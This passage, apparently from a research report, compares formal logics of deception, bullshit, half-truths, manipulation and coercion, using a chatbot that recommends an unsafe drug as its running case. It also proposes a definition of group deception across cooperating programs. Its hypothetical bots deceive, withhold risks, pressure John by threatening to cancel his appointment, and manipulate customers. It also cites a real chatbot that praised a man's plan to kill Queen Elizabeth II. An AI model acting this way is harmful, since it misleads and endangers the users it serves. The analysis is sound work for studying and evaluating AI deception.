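Each row is a moment. John cannot tell any of the four worlds apart, and only world a, in which the bot recommends an unsafe drug, is implausible to him. The bot knows which row it is in and finds both worlds in that row plausible. No action changes whether the drug is safe. In the completed histories, John takes the drug after a recommendation and does not take it after silence.

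Before the bot acts, John does not believe that the drug is safe, because world b is plausible to him. At world a, the verdict follows in five steps:

1. After the recommendation, only worlds a and c remain. John finds only c plausible, so he believes that the drug is safe.
2. After silence, worlds b and d remain. Both are plausible to him, so he does not believe that the drug is safe.
3. The bot's options at this moment are a and b. By recommending the drug it guarantees John's belief, and world b shows that the belief was not inevitable.
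4. The bot cannot rule out a or b ex ante, but given its choice only a is left. So it knows that it is deliberately bringing about John's belief, which means that it persuades him.
5. The drug is unsafe in both a and b. The bot therefore believes, and even knows, that the claim is false, and it deceives John.

At world c, the first four steps work the same way, but the bot knows that the drug is safe, so it persuades John honestly. After the message, John has the same information in both cases, so he cannot tell whether the bot has deceived him.

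The model also makes it easy to see how the verdict changes with the agents' information:

| What the bot knows or believes | What John finds implausible | Persuades | Deceives | Smooth-talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the drug is unsafe | a | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows that the drug is safe | a | Yes | No | No |
| Cannot tell, but believes it is unsafe | a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cannot tell, but believes it is safe | a | Yes | No | Yes |
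| Cannot tell and has no belief either way | a | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows that the drug is unsafe | Nothing | No | No | No |

When the bot cannot tell whether the drug is safe, its information set contains all four worlds. It still persuades John, because a recommendation convinces him in both rows. If it considers only a and b plausible, it believes that the drug is unsafe and therefore deceives him. It also smooth-talks him, because given its choice, it cannot rule out either a or c and so does not *know* whether the drug is safe.

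A bot that finds only c and d plausible believes what it persuades John of, yet it also counts as a smooth-talker. This is a defect in the definition, because hardly any adviser knows a drug's side effects in EVAL's strict sense. The definition would put a doctor who recommends a well-tested medicine in the same category as the journalist with the rumour.

The formula does not match its explanation either. Bonnet and colleagues write that the smooth-talker should believe neither that the claim is true nor that it is false, but their formula only rules out knowing either. They also say that smooth-talking is formally equivalent to what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit, but the definitions differ. Sakama and colleagues require that the speaker have no *belief* about whether the statement is true, and they do not require that the hearer be convinced. They also prove that nobody can both lie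 and bullshit with the same statement, whereas an EVAL agent can deceive and smooth-talk at once.

Replacing knowledge with belief in EVAL's definition removes the overlap. Every case of persuasion is then exactly one of sincere, deceptive or smooth-talking. In the table, only the bot with no belief either way would remain a smooth-talker.

Whether such a bot also deceives John when the drug is unsafe is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Bas van Fraassen, in which Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it happens to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael does not deceive her, because he does not believe that the bridge is dangerous. Thomas Carson has formulated a broader definition, under which the claim must be false and the deceiver must merely not believe that it is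 true. Michael then does deceive Gertrude. EVAL can express this version as well:

Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ X¬φ ∧ ¬B_i Xφ

In the last row of the table, John finds all four worlds plausible, so the recommendation leaves him undecided and the bot has not deceived him. Bonnet and colleagues state that they capture only successful deception. This matches ordinary usage, since "deceive", like "convince", implies success. But researchers who test language models often want to count failed attempts too. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not".

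Representing a failed attempt requires a larger model, because in this one the bot knows how John will react. Suppose we add a second copy of the four worlds with a sceptical John, and the bot cannot tell the two Johns apart but expects the trusting one. If it recommends the unsafe drug to the sceptical John, it wrongly believes that it is persuading him. One could call this attempted deception, and Bpost can express it. But in the larger model the bot does not deceive the trusting John either, because persuasion requires it to know how he will react. Anyone who uses EVAL to judge a system with many unfamiliar users will probably have to weaken this requirement.

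### Malevolence without a causal link

Suppose John's history is bad for him at world a because he becomes addicted. The bot knows this, so its deception is malevolent. But now suppose an incurable disease makes John's history bad at world b as well. The formula B_Bot X(B_John safe → bad_John) is still true, because it contains an ordinary conditional. It is true as long as the bot considers no world plausible where John believes the claim and his history is not bad, whether or not the belief causes the harm.

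A carer who comforts a dying patient with a kind lie would therefore count as a malevolent deceiver if the patient's history is bound to be bad. A swindler would count as benevolent if the victim's life will go well anyway.

The definition of recklessness has a similar problem. It uses knowledge where the definition of malevolence uses belief, so a bot that believes but does not know that its message will harm John is both malevolent and reckless. A deceiver that knows the outcome will be neutral also counts as reckless, because it knows neither that believing the claim is good for the user nor that it is bad. Under Bonnet and colleagues' general explanation of utility, an addictive drug that relieves pain has a neutral outcome, so a bot that knew exactly what would happen to John would be reckless but not malevolent. Premise 9 avoids this result only because it counts addiction as bad whether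 or not the drug works.

One way to require a causal link in EVAL is to use the deliberative operator:

Bpost_i [i dstit] X(Rat_j → bad_j)

In words, i believes, given its choice, that it deliberately sees to it that things will go badly for j if j is rational. This formula is false in the incurable-disease case because the harm is inevitable. It is true in the original case because the recommendation leads a rational John to take the drug and silence does not.

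However, this formula links the harm to the message, not to the belief. Suppose John is driving when the message arrives, looks at his phone and crashes. If the bot expected this, the formula can be true even though John's belief about the drug did not cause the crash. EVAL has no operation that changes his belief while leaving the message in place.

Causal models do have such an operation. They describe how each variable depends on others, so one can set a variable to a chosen value and calculate what would follow. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses them to define harm. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility for that person is below a default level. The event is always compared with an alternative that would have produced a different outcome. In John's case, one could compare what happened with what would have happened if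 he had read the same message but not believed it.

Simply asking whether John would have been better off without the deception can give the wrong answer. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp, so the refugees would have died anyway, but intuitively the drone still harmed them. Similarly, if another website would have persuaded John a minute later, he would have become addicted even without the bot. Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation can handle such cases because it lets us keep some actual facts fixed in the comparison, such as the fact that the other website never contacted him.

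The choice of default also matters, and Beckers and colleagues regard it as an advantage that people can disagree about it openly. Suppose John has already decided to take the drug and asks the bot whether it is safe. A false reassurance may make no difference to him compared with silence, but it leaves him worse off than an honest warning would. To set the default, a modeller has to decide whether John was entitled to expect silence or a warning.

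EVAL's fixed labels also work poorly when the harm is the loss of something good. Persuading John to skip a treatment that would have cured him may turn a good history into a neutral one. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparing the actual outcome with what would otherwise have happened, without classifying any state as bad in itself. By this definition John has been harmed, but the deception is not malevolent in EVAL because his history is not bad.

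A verdict of malevolence also doesn't settle whether a system has broken the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans a deceptive technique only if its objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Guidelines on the Act also require a plausible causal link. In EVAL, a deceiver can be malevolent without changing what the user does. But the ban can apply because of a technique's effect alone, and it covers harm to people other than the user.

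### What the restrictor changes

Now suppose Ann may remove the pills while the bot sends its message. This doubles the number of worlds from four to eight, since she could either remove the pills or leave them in each original world. John still finds a world implausible only if the bot recommends an unsafe drug in it.

If the bot recommends the unsafe drug and Ann removes the pills, two worlds remain for John, one in which the drug is unsafe and one in which it is safe, but only the second is plausible to him. He therefore believes the drug is safe, just as he would have if Ann had done nothing, and the bot still deceives him. Ann has prevented him from taking those pills, but he keeps his false belief and might buy the drug again.

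A warning from Ann would end John's false belief about the drug but leave him not knowing what to think. Suppose she tells him after the bot's message that the drug is dangerous, and he trusts her as much as the bot. He had considered it implausible that the two would contradict each other, so her warning rules out every world he found plausible, and EVAL resets his beliefs. The bot still deceived him in the step before the warning.

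The conclusion that the bot deceives John requires that he not be certain Ann will leave the pills alone. If he is certain, her removing them would reset his beliefs, so the message does not guarantee that he will believe the drug is safe. The bot then does not count as deceiving him, even in histories where she does nothing and he believes the whole message. This result is a side effect of the reset and not a plausible reason to clear the bot of deception.

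The kind of deception depends on what the bot expects to happen to John. If it expects Ann to remove the pills, it does not believe that he will become addicted, and if it expects a neutral outcome for him, its deception is reckless instead of malevolent. If it does not expect her to intervene, its deception is malevolent, and its conduct is no better even if Ann removes the pills before John takes any.

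Ann's intervention has a larger effect when the claim is the conditional "if I take the drug now, I will be fine". Once the pills are gone, John cannot take one, so the conditional is trivially true. A bot that expects the removal therefore believes the conditional will be true and does not deceive John about it, however dangerous the drug is. If the removal is inevitable, the bot does not even persuade John, because he will believe the conditional whatever the bot says.

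If a bot does not expect the removal and is sure that John will take the drug, it believes that the conditional will be false. If it also knows that its message will make him believe the conditional, and that he might not have believed it otherwise, it deceives him, even though the removal makes the conditional true. A bot that knows more about Ann's plans could send the same message without deceiving him.

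Strengthening the conditional to cover every open history does not solve this problem:

□(take → X¬addicted)

This version no longer requires the bot to predict a sale. If the drug is unsafe and John can take it, the claim is false whether or not he does. But once the pills are gone, no open history contains an action of taking them, so the strengthened claim is trivially true as well. When an advisory system includes a restrictor, the modeller should therefore express safety claims as facts about the product, so that their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can use it.

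## Choosing among rival definitions of deception

Under EVAL, the bot is a deceiver because of what it knows and believes, whatever its aim. Some other logics also require an intention, some consider only the message, and some depend on whether the user can see the influence. A chatbot can therefore deceive its user under one definition but not another, so a modeller has to know which operator makes the difference.

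### Lies, bullshit, withheld information and half-truths

Sakama and colleagues use two operators in addition to belief. I_i φ means that agent i intends φ to be true, and C_ij φ means that i communicates φ to j, in words or otherwise.

| Category | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ | i tells j something i believes to be false, and intends j to believe it |
| Bullshit | C_ij φ ∧ ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i ¬φ | i tells j something without believing it to be true or false |
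| Withholding information | ¬C_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i ¬B_j φ | i keeps quiet about something i believes, and intends j not to believe it |
| Half-truth | C_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ I_i B_j φ ∧ ¬B_i B_j ψ ∧ B_i B_j (φ → ψ) ∧ B_i ¬ψ ∧ ¬C_ij ¬ψ ∧ I_i B_j ψ | i sincerely tells j that φ, and intends j to infer ψ, which i believes to be false |

For the suitor who truthfully mentions his permanent job, φ is "I have a permanent job" and ψ is "my income is stable".

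Bullshit is the only category that does not require an intention. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may recommend stocks without having any idea whether they are a good investment or caring whether the client believes the advice. A salesperson on commission who praises an unfamiliar product does care whether the customer believes the claim, so Sakama and colleagues call it intentional bullshit and add I_i B_j φ to the formula.

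The definition of lying also has a variant for speakers who cannot hope to be believed. Suppose a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot intend the agent to believe this, only to think that the boss believes it, which is written I_i B_j B_i φ.

The axioms imply several relations between the categories. Anyone who communicates φ and intends the hearer to believe it is sincere, lying or bullshitting. Anyone who lies that φ also withholds ¬φ, and anyone who tells a half-truth withholds the fact that ψ is false. A message that combines a lie with a sincere statement is still a lie.

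None of these acts has to succeed, but deception does. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a causal connective, φ ⇒ ψ, which means that φ brings about ψ, and sketch four kinds of deception:

- by lying: the lie that φ ⇒ B_j φ
- by bullshitting: the intentional bullshit that φ ⇒ B_j φ
- by withholding information: withholding φ ⇒ B_j ¬φ
- by a half-truth: the half-truth ⇒ B_j ψ

In the formula for withheld information, unlike the others, the intention does not match the result. Someone who withholds φ intends only that the hearer not believe φ, but the hearer counts as deceived when he believes ¬φ. If the bot keeps quiet about addiction so that John won't think about it, and he concludes that the drug is safe, the bot has deceived him even though it never intended him to believe that. A modeller who wants the intention to match the result can add I_i B_j ¬φ.

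Sakama and colleagues also rank the categories. An agent should not lie if bullshit would achieve its aim, should not bullshit if silence would, and should not keep silent if a half-truth would. This ranking measures how far the agent's words depart from its beliefs. We can infer little from it about the user, who may end up with the same false belief about the drug in all four cases.

### A lie without an intention

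Van Ditmarsch and colleagues begin with Augustine's definition of a liar as someone who says what he believes to be false and intends others to believe it. Their formal model omits this intention. A lie that φ requires only that φ is false if the speaker is outside the model, and only that the speaker believes φ is false if she is one of the agents. They note that a second relation between worlds, for each agent's preferences, could represent the intention, but they do not develop this.

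The version with an outside speaker is a reasonable simplification for studying what a lie does to its hearers. It is unsuitable for judging a chatbot, because it would count the chatbot's honest mistakes as lies.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also analyse a game in which lying misleads nobody. In their version of Liar's Dice, both players stake a euro, and one of them tosses a coin and hides the result. If she announces tails, she loses her euro. If she announces heads, she adds a euro, and her opponent either gives up or challenges her. Her best strategy is to announce heads falsely one third of the time when the coin lands tails. When she does, she says something she believes to be false and hopes her opponent will believe it. But he knows the game, and after her announcement he still considers both results possible. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that this bluffing isn't really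 lying, since the players are supposed to do it.

### Manipulation as concealed use of another agent

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, start from what the influencer does with the other agent. A manipulator deliberately uses the victim as an instrument and makes sure that the victim does not notice. ("BIAT" stands for "bringing it about that".)

The definition depends on the word "deliberately", and Leturc and Bonnet reject the standard stit operator that Lorini and Sartor use for it. If a driver crashes a car on purpose to collect the insurance money and someone on the road dies, this operator counts the death as deliberate, because it followed from the driver's choice and was not inevitable. Leturc and Bonnet argue that the driver deliberately caused only the crash.

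They therefore use two operators. E_i φ means that i's actions lead to φ, side effects included. D_i φ means that φ is one of i's deliberate effects. To evaluate D_i φ, the modeller lists some sets of worlds for each agent at each world. D_i φ is true if the set of worlds where φ holds is itself on the list. The operator obeys these rules:

- Deliberate effects are real effects: D_i φ → E_i φ.
- No one deliberately brings about a logical truth.
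- An agent knows which of its effects are deliberate and which are not.
- If φ and ψ are both deliberate effects, so is φ ∧ ψ. The converse fails. Someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and deliberately eat the hazelnuts.

The car-crash argument is weaker against EVAL than against Lorini and Sartor's operator alone. EVAL's definitions of persuasion and influence put ex post knowledge in front of the stit operator, so a driver who does not know that anyone is on the road does not knowingly see to the death. The disagreement remains for a driver who does know. Sakama and colleagues' intention operator also avoids the inference, because an agent can intend φ and believe that φ will lead to ψ without intending ψ. D goes further by blocking the inference from a whole to its parts. However, the modeller has to list the deliberate effects by hand, because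 the logic does not derive them from what the agent does or wants.

With these operators, Leturc and Bonnet define four notions that matter for advisers:

| Notion | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | D_i (E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j D_i E_j φ) | An advertiser uses subliminal images to sell a product |
| Coercion | D_i (D_j φ ∧ K_j D_i D_j φ) | A robber points a gun at someone to get their wallet |
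| Source concealment | D_i (B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j D_i B_j φ) | A trader spreads rumours without revealing that they are part of a strategy |
| Credible lie | B_i ¬φ ∧ D_i (B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ) | i makes j believe a claim and hides that i believes the opposite |

The full formulas also allow the deliberate effect to include one more statement from a fixed finite list. This covers agents who deliberately bring about a combined effect without deliberately bringing about each part of it.

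The table's formula for manipulation is one of eight versions, which differ in whether the victim acts deliberately, whether the manipulator causes or prevents an action, and whether the concealment concerns knowledge or belief. Ann's removal of the pills is a preventive version if she hides them while John is out and makes sure he doesn't find out. Keeping a victim from knowing about the influence is easier than keeping him from believing in it, since a victim who strongly suspects it but can't be certain still doesn't know.

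Two of these formulas cover more than their names suggest. Source concealment does not require a false claim, so someone who passes on an accurate tip anonymously meets the condition. Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence by means of pressure, but their formula has no operator for pressure. It requires only that i deliberately gets j to act deliberately and makes sure j knows it. Ann could meet this condition by openly persuading John to go for a walk.

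Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, points to everyday cases of open emotional manipulation, including some in which the victim actively cooperates. If Ann tells John that he will break her heart unless he stops taking the pills, and both understand what she is doing, this cannot count as manipulation under Leturc and Bonnet's definition, though it may count as coercion.

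### The seller and the customer

Leturc and Bonnet illustrate their definitions with an online seller who tells a customer that the product is the best available, and that the customer is free to check this. The model has four worlds:

| World | What happens | What the seller deliberately brings about |
|---|---|---|
| w | The seller builds trust to get the customer to buy, and the customer buys | Trust, the purchase and the concealment of this strategy |
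| v | The customer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller is not deliberately bringing about the purchase | Trust |
| u | The customer buys without trusting the seller and knows that the seller meant this to happen | The purchase and the customer's knowledge of this |
| a | The customer neither trusts the seller nor buys | Neither trust nor a purchase |

The seller always knows which world is actual. The customer can recognise u and a but cannot tell w from v.

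At w, the seller manipulates the customer. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The customer's actions lead to a purchase at w, v and u. This set of worlds is on the seller's list at w, so the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy. The set is also on the list at u, but not at v.
2. At w, the customer cannot rule out v, and so does not know that the seller is deliberately getting them to buy.
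3. The customer lacks this knowledge at w, v and a. This set is on the seller's list at w too, so the ignorance is also a deliberate effect.
4. Two deliberate effects combine into one, so the formula for manipulation is true.

The manipulation does not depend on a lie. The model includes no fact about the product's quality, so the product may be as good as the seller claims. The customer knows at both w and v that the seller is trying to win trust, so the seller hides only the purpose of the attempt.

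World v is meant to be the one without manipulation, but the formula is true there too, which Leturc and Bonnet do not mention. The customer both buys and does not know of any strategy in w and v, which are also exactly the worlds where the customer trusts the seller. At v the seller deliberately builds trust, so {w, v} is on the list, and D gives the same result for any two statements that are true in the same worlds. The seller therefore counts as a manipulator at v without deliberately getting anyone to buy.

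Adding worlds to separate trust from buying would not be enough. The extra statement in the full formula can be "the seller does not deliberately get the customer to buy", which reduces {w, v} to {v}, and {v} is on the seller's list at v. A better repair is to require both deliberate effects separately:

D_i E_j φ ∧ D_i ¬K_j D_i E_j φ

This is true at w and false at v. But it misses a seller who deliberately brings about only the combination of purchase and concealment, which is the kind of agent the extra statement was meant to cover.

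The formula for coercion is true at u, because the seller deliberately gets the customer to buy and to know it, and the customer deliberately buys. But nobody has threatened anyone there. A customer who sees through a sales pitch and buys anyway would probably not feel coerced, so a modeller should add a condition that the seller made refusing worse for the customer. None of the formulas for manipulation, coercion or deception is true at a.

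### Five cases under four definitions

The definitions are easiest to compare on the same cases. Suppose that in each case the bot knows how John will react and wants him to react that way. It hides what it is doing from him in every case but the last, where it acts openly.

- **A known falsehood:** the bot knows that the drug is addictive and tells John that it is harmless. He believes it.
- **A claim without evidence:** the bot has no belief about whether the drug is addictive and tells John that it is harmless. He believes it.
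- **A misleading truth:** the bot knows that the drug is addictive. It tells John, truthfully, that nobody in the clinical trial became addicted, but the trial lasted two days. He concludes that the drug is harmless.
- **Silence:** the bot knows that the drug is addictive and offers it without comment. John expects a warning about any such risk, so he concludes that it is harmless.
- **Open pressure:** the bot tells John, truthfully, that it will cancel his doctor's appointment unless he buys the drug. He buys it, which he would not have done otherwise.

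For van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the table uses the version in which the speaker is an agent in the model.

| Case | Bonnet and colleagues (EVAL) | Sakama and colleagues | Van Ditmarsch and colleagues | Leturc and Bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | Deception | Deception by lying | Lie | Credible lie |
| Claim without evidence | Smooth-talking | Deception by bullshitting | No lie | Source concealment |
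| Misleading truth | Deception | Deception by a half-truth | No lie | Credible lie |
| Silence | Deception | Deception by withholding information | No verdict | Credible lie |
| Open pressure | Influence without deception | Sincere communication | No lie | Coercion |

If the bot also uses John's belief to get him to buy the drug and hides that it is doing so, the cases in the first four rows count as manipulation too under Leturc and Bonnet's definition.

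The definitions disagree about claims made without evidence because they set different conditions on what the speaker believes. EVAL's deception, the credible lie and van Ditmarsch and colleagues' lie all require the speaker to believe that the claim is false (B_i ¬φ). Sakama and colleagues accept the weaker condition that the speaker believes neither φ nor its negation, provided that the speaker intends the hearer to believe φ. Without that intention, as with the consultant who charges by the hour, the claim is still bullshit but not deception. In EVAL, the consultant and the salesperson both smooth-talk their clients if they know that the clients will believe them.

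How a definition classifies the misleading truth depends on whether its logic has a communication operator. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues judge the sentence that the bot announced, which is true. Sakama and colleagues have separate formulas for what the speaker communicates and what the hearer infers. Neither EVAL nor the logic of Leturc and Bonnet has an operator for the content of a message, so only John's resulting belief counts. Leturc and Bonnet's formula therefore classifies the case as a "credible lie", although the bot has said nothing false. Bonnet and colleagues, who do not model intentions, describe truthful misleading as plain persuasion, but their formula for deception already covers this case.

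The logic of van Ditmarsch and colleagues cannot classify silence as deceptive or not, because it needs an announcement to update the model. EVAL treats doing nothing as an action, which can deceive John if a warning would have prevented his false belief. Sakama and colleagues write silence as ¬C_ij φ. If John had not expected a warning and had remained undecided about the risk, the bot would still be withholding information from him, but it would no longer be deceiving him under either of these definitions.

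The formula for withholding also applies to a homeowner who refuses to tell a robber where the valuables are. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that their logic cannot express a duty to inform. Advisers often have such a duty, so a modeller who wants to condemn the bot's silence has to add it to the logic.

Only Leturc and Bonnet have a special term for the open pressure, because only their definitions refer to what the victim knows about the influence. In the other three logics, the bot has told John something true and he has made a choice. EVAL also represents the bot's influence on that choice, but with the same operator it would use for a friendly recommendation.

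### Should deception require an intention?

Most philosophers would say that deception requires intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, which excludes misleading someone by accident. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) also include intention in their definition, and add that a deceiver needs a model of the other agent's mind. They argue that without one, the false belief may just result from some random action.

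EVAL already excludes such accidents, because the persuader must know what its choice will make the user believe. The argument about accidents therefore supports requiring knowledge as much as it supports requiring intention. To decide between them, we need cases where an agent has one without the other.

An agent can foresee a false belief without intending it. Suppose John asks a pharmacy's bot whether he needs a prescription for a drug. He doesn't, and the bot says so because he asked. It knows that he will wrongly infer that the drug isn't addictive, and that a warning would have prevented this. In EVAL the bot deceives him, but for Sakama and colleagues it does not even tell a half-truth, because it does not intend him to draw that inference.

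An agent can also intend to cause a false belief without knowing that it will, like the Liar's Dice player who merely hopes to succeed. If a bot tells a sceptical user something it believes is false, hoping to be believed, Sakama and colleagues count this as lying, and also as deception if the user believes it. EVAL does not count even the successful lie as deception, because the bot did not know that it would succeed.

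The pharmacy case seems to favour EVAL from the user's point of view. John is just as wrong about the drug whatever the bot's purpose was, and one more sentence from the bot would have prevented his mistake. Requiring an intention would also give the operator of such a bot an easy excuse. But a definition that requires only knowledge can be too strict on the speaker. An adviser may know that each of its possible answers, including silence, will leave the user with a different false belief. None of these beliefs is inevitable, so in EVAL the adviser deceives the user even if it chooses the answer that misleads least, whereas a definition that requires intention clears it.

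Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked logical definitions of deception against a list of conditions from the philosophical literature. The deceiver must believe that the claim is false (or at least not believe it), direct the deception at someone, intend to deceive, provide evidence that leads to the belief, and succeed, but need not make a statement. None of the definitions met all of these conditions. One by Andrew Jones and Babak Firozabadi failed only on intention, which Heidenreich considered a minor problem because some philosophers also reject that condition. EVAL would get much the same result because it has no intention operator, and it roughly meets the evidence condition because its agents change their beliefs by observing actions.

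### Ascribing intentions to software

A definition of deception that requires intention is hard to apply to software. Sakama and colleagues treat intention as a primitive relation between worlds, and in Leturc and Bonnet's logic the modeller lists the deliberate effects. Neither logic includes a method for identifying that relation or those effects in a program.

Leaving out intention makes the task easier, but the definitions still refer to beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) maintains that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic test, by which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The same test could apply to intentions. A stricter view of belief would also require an internal structure that represents what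 the system believes.

*AI Deception* defines deception by its effects. A system deceives if its signals lead the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system has intentions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, by contrast, requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour.

The choice depends partly on what the definition is for. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a broad behavioural definition can help classify risks, but is too coarse to show that deception explains why a model behaved as it did. For instance, an experimenter may find an internal property that controls whether a model's output is truthful without showing that the model produces false output *because* that output misleads someone.

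Some recent work replaces intention with something easier to define. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, define manipulation by belief change, concealment and intent, but express intent as i's current belief that j will believe φ at the next step. Their example comes from the conversation between a chatbot and a man who was later convicted over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wrote that killing her was his purpose, and the chatbot called it wise. When he asked why, it replied that he was well trained. In their model, the strength of his belief in his purpose rises from 0.2 to 0.8 after the praise, falls to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 after the reply.

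Brännström and colleagues conclude that the chatbot successfully manipulated the man. But this verdict depends on beliefs they assign to both sides, and they say such beliefs are not observable. Their model even classifies the man's opening message as a lie, because in the model he did not yet believe what he wrote. Their definition also turns intent back into foresight. The pharmacy's bot would intend John's false inference because it expects him to make it, while the player in Liar's Dice would not intend to be believed if she doesn't expect to be.

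Francis Ward and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent caused an outcome intentionally. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains it, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To apply the test, we suppose that the outcome is guaranteed whichever policy the agent chooses. If some alternative policy would then be just as good for the agent, the agent caused the outcome intentionally. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it has no influence over.

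This test gives the result Leturc and Bonnet wanted for the car crash, without needing a list of deliberate effects. If the damage to the car were guaranteed, the driver would have no reason to crash, so the driver intends the damage. If the death were guaranteed, the driver would still need to crash to get the insurance money, so the death is a side effect.

To test John's bot, we imagine that John will believe the drug is safe whatever the bot tells him. If the bot would then rank sending him a plain price list as highly as recommending the drug, it recommended the drug in order to create the belief. The pharmacy's bot would still rank answering his question higher, so it did not intend to mislead him. To apply the test, the modeller needs to know how the system ranks its policies in situations that have not occurred. A log of its messages does not contain these rankings, but experiments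 that change what the system can gain from a false belief may provide some evidence.

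## Judging a system in which no single agent deceives

EVAL and its rivals define deception for a single agent, which must both cause the user's belief and at least doubt that it is true. In an advisory system, one part can cause the belief while another doubts it. Two cases constructed for this report illustrate this. In the first, one agent knows about a risk and another gives the advice. In the second, one agent removes the best option and another truthfully recommends the best of those left.

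### Constructed case 1: an adviser that does not know

An online pharmacy runs two programs. A records agent reads clinical files and knows that a drug is addictive. An adviser writes to customers, cannot see the files and believes that the drug is safe. It recommends the drug to John, who trusts it. The four worlds used earlier for deception are enough to model this:

| | Adviser recommends the drug | Adviser keeps silent |
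|---|---|---|
| Drug is unsafe | a | b |
| Drug is safe | c | d |

The actual world is a, and John again finds only a implausible. The adviser cannot tell the four worlds apart and finds only c and d plausible. The records agent knows which row it is in, and for now its only available action is to do nothing.

The adviser persuades John that the drug is safe but does not deceive him, because it believes this itself. The records agent knows the drug is not safe, but it has only one option, and an agent with only one option cannot deliberately see to anything. Suppose it could warn John at the same moment as the adviser makes its recommendation, and the warning would keep him from believing the drug is safe. Its silence would still not guarantee his belief, since the adviser might also keep silent. But the adviser's recommendation would no longer guarantee the belief either, so only the two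 programs together would persuade John.

### What the agents know together

Logicians describe the combined information of a group as distributed knowledge. (The letters DK are used for it here, since D already stands for deliberate effects.)

DK_H φ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that no member of group H can tell apart from w.

A group can distinguish two worlds if at least one of its members can. At world a, the adviser cannot rule out any world, but the records agent can rule out c and d. The drug is unsafe in both remaining worlds, so the two agents have distributed knowledge that it is unsafe.

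In this example one member already knows the fact, but a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that none of its members knows. If one program knows that the drug contains a certain compound and another knows that the compound is addictive, they have distributed knowledge of the risk, although neither knows about it.

Distributed knowledge describes a group's situation before its members share information, so it is not quite what they would know if they pooled that information, as people often describe it. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows the difference. For example, the pharmacy's programs have distributed knowledge that "the drug is unsafe and the adviser does not know it", but the adviser can never know this, because telling the adviser makes it false. The paper adds a second operator for what is true after the members have shared everything. Its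 laws imply that the adviser would then know a plain fact, such as that the drug is unsafe, if and only if the group had distributed knowledge of it beforehand, so the popular description is accurate for facts of this kind.

How agents share information can also affect what they could learn. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, compare twelve definitions. Under the usual one, given above, the agents might merge their databases. Under others, they can only tell each other statements they know, and sometimes they would learn less. All twelve describe what the agents could learn, whether or not they share anything.

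### A candidate definition of group deception

EVAL already has operators for coalitions. [H dstit]φ is the deliberative operator applied to a joint action by the members of H. Bonnet and colleagues define these operators but use them only for single agents when they come to persuasion and deception. If we add distributed knowledge to the logic, we can define what a group's combined information establishes given its joint choice:

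DKpost_H φ = for every joint action δ of H: choose(δ) → DK_H(choose(δ) → φ)

A natural candidate for group deception is then:

GroupDeceives(H, j, φ) = DKpost_H ([H dstit] X B_j φ ∧ X¬φ)

In words, the members' combined information, together with their choices, establishes that they deliberately see to it that j will next believe φ, and that φ will be false. The pharmacy's two programs meet this condition at world a:

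1. Their combined information leaves worlds a and b. Given that the adviser recommends the drug, only a is left.
2. At a, their joint action guarantees that John will believe the drug is safe. World b shows that this was not inevitable.
3. The drug is unsafe at a.

The definition uses knowledge because combined *belief* becomes inconsistent when members disagree. The adviser finds only c and d plausible, while the records agent's plausible worlds are in the other row. No world is plausible to both, so the group would "believe" every statement, including contradictions. The drawback of using knowledge is that the claim has to be false, which EVAL does not require of a single deceiver.

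If the formula is true of one group, it is true of every larger group containing it, because new members only add information and cannot undo what the others guarantee. Ann would then count as a co-deceiver, and so would John himself. We should therefore require that a deceiving group has no smaller group within it that meets the condition, and that it does not include the user.

### Knowledge that could not have reached the adviser

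A worse problem is that the formula depends on whether the information exists, not on whether it could have reached the adviser. If the records agent is replaced with a retired chemist abroad who knows that the drug is addictive but has never heard of the pharmacy, the adviser and the chemist satisfy the definition, including its restrictions. When an adviser makes an honest mistake, someone somewhere usually knows better, so most such mistakes would count as group deception. The same applies to two unconnected programs in one company.

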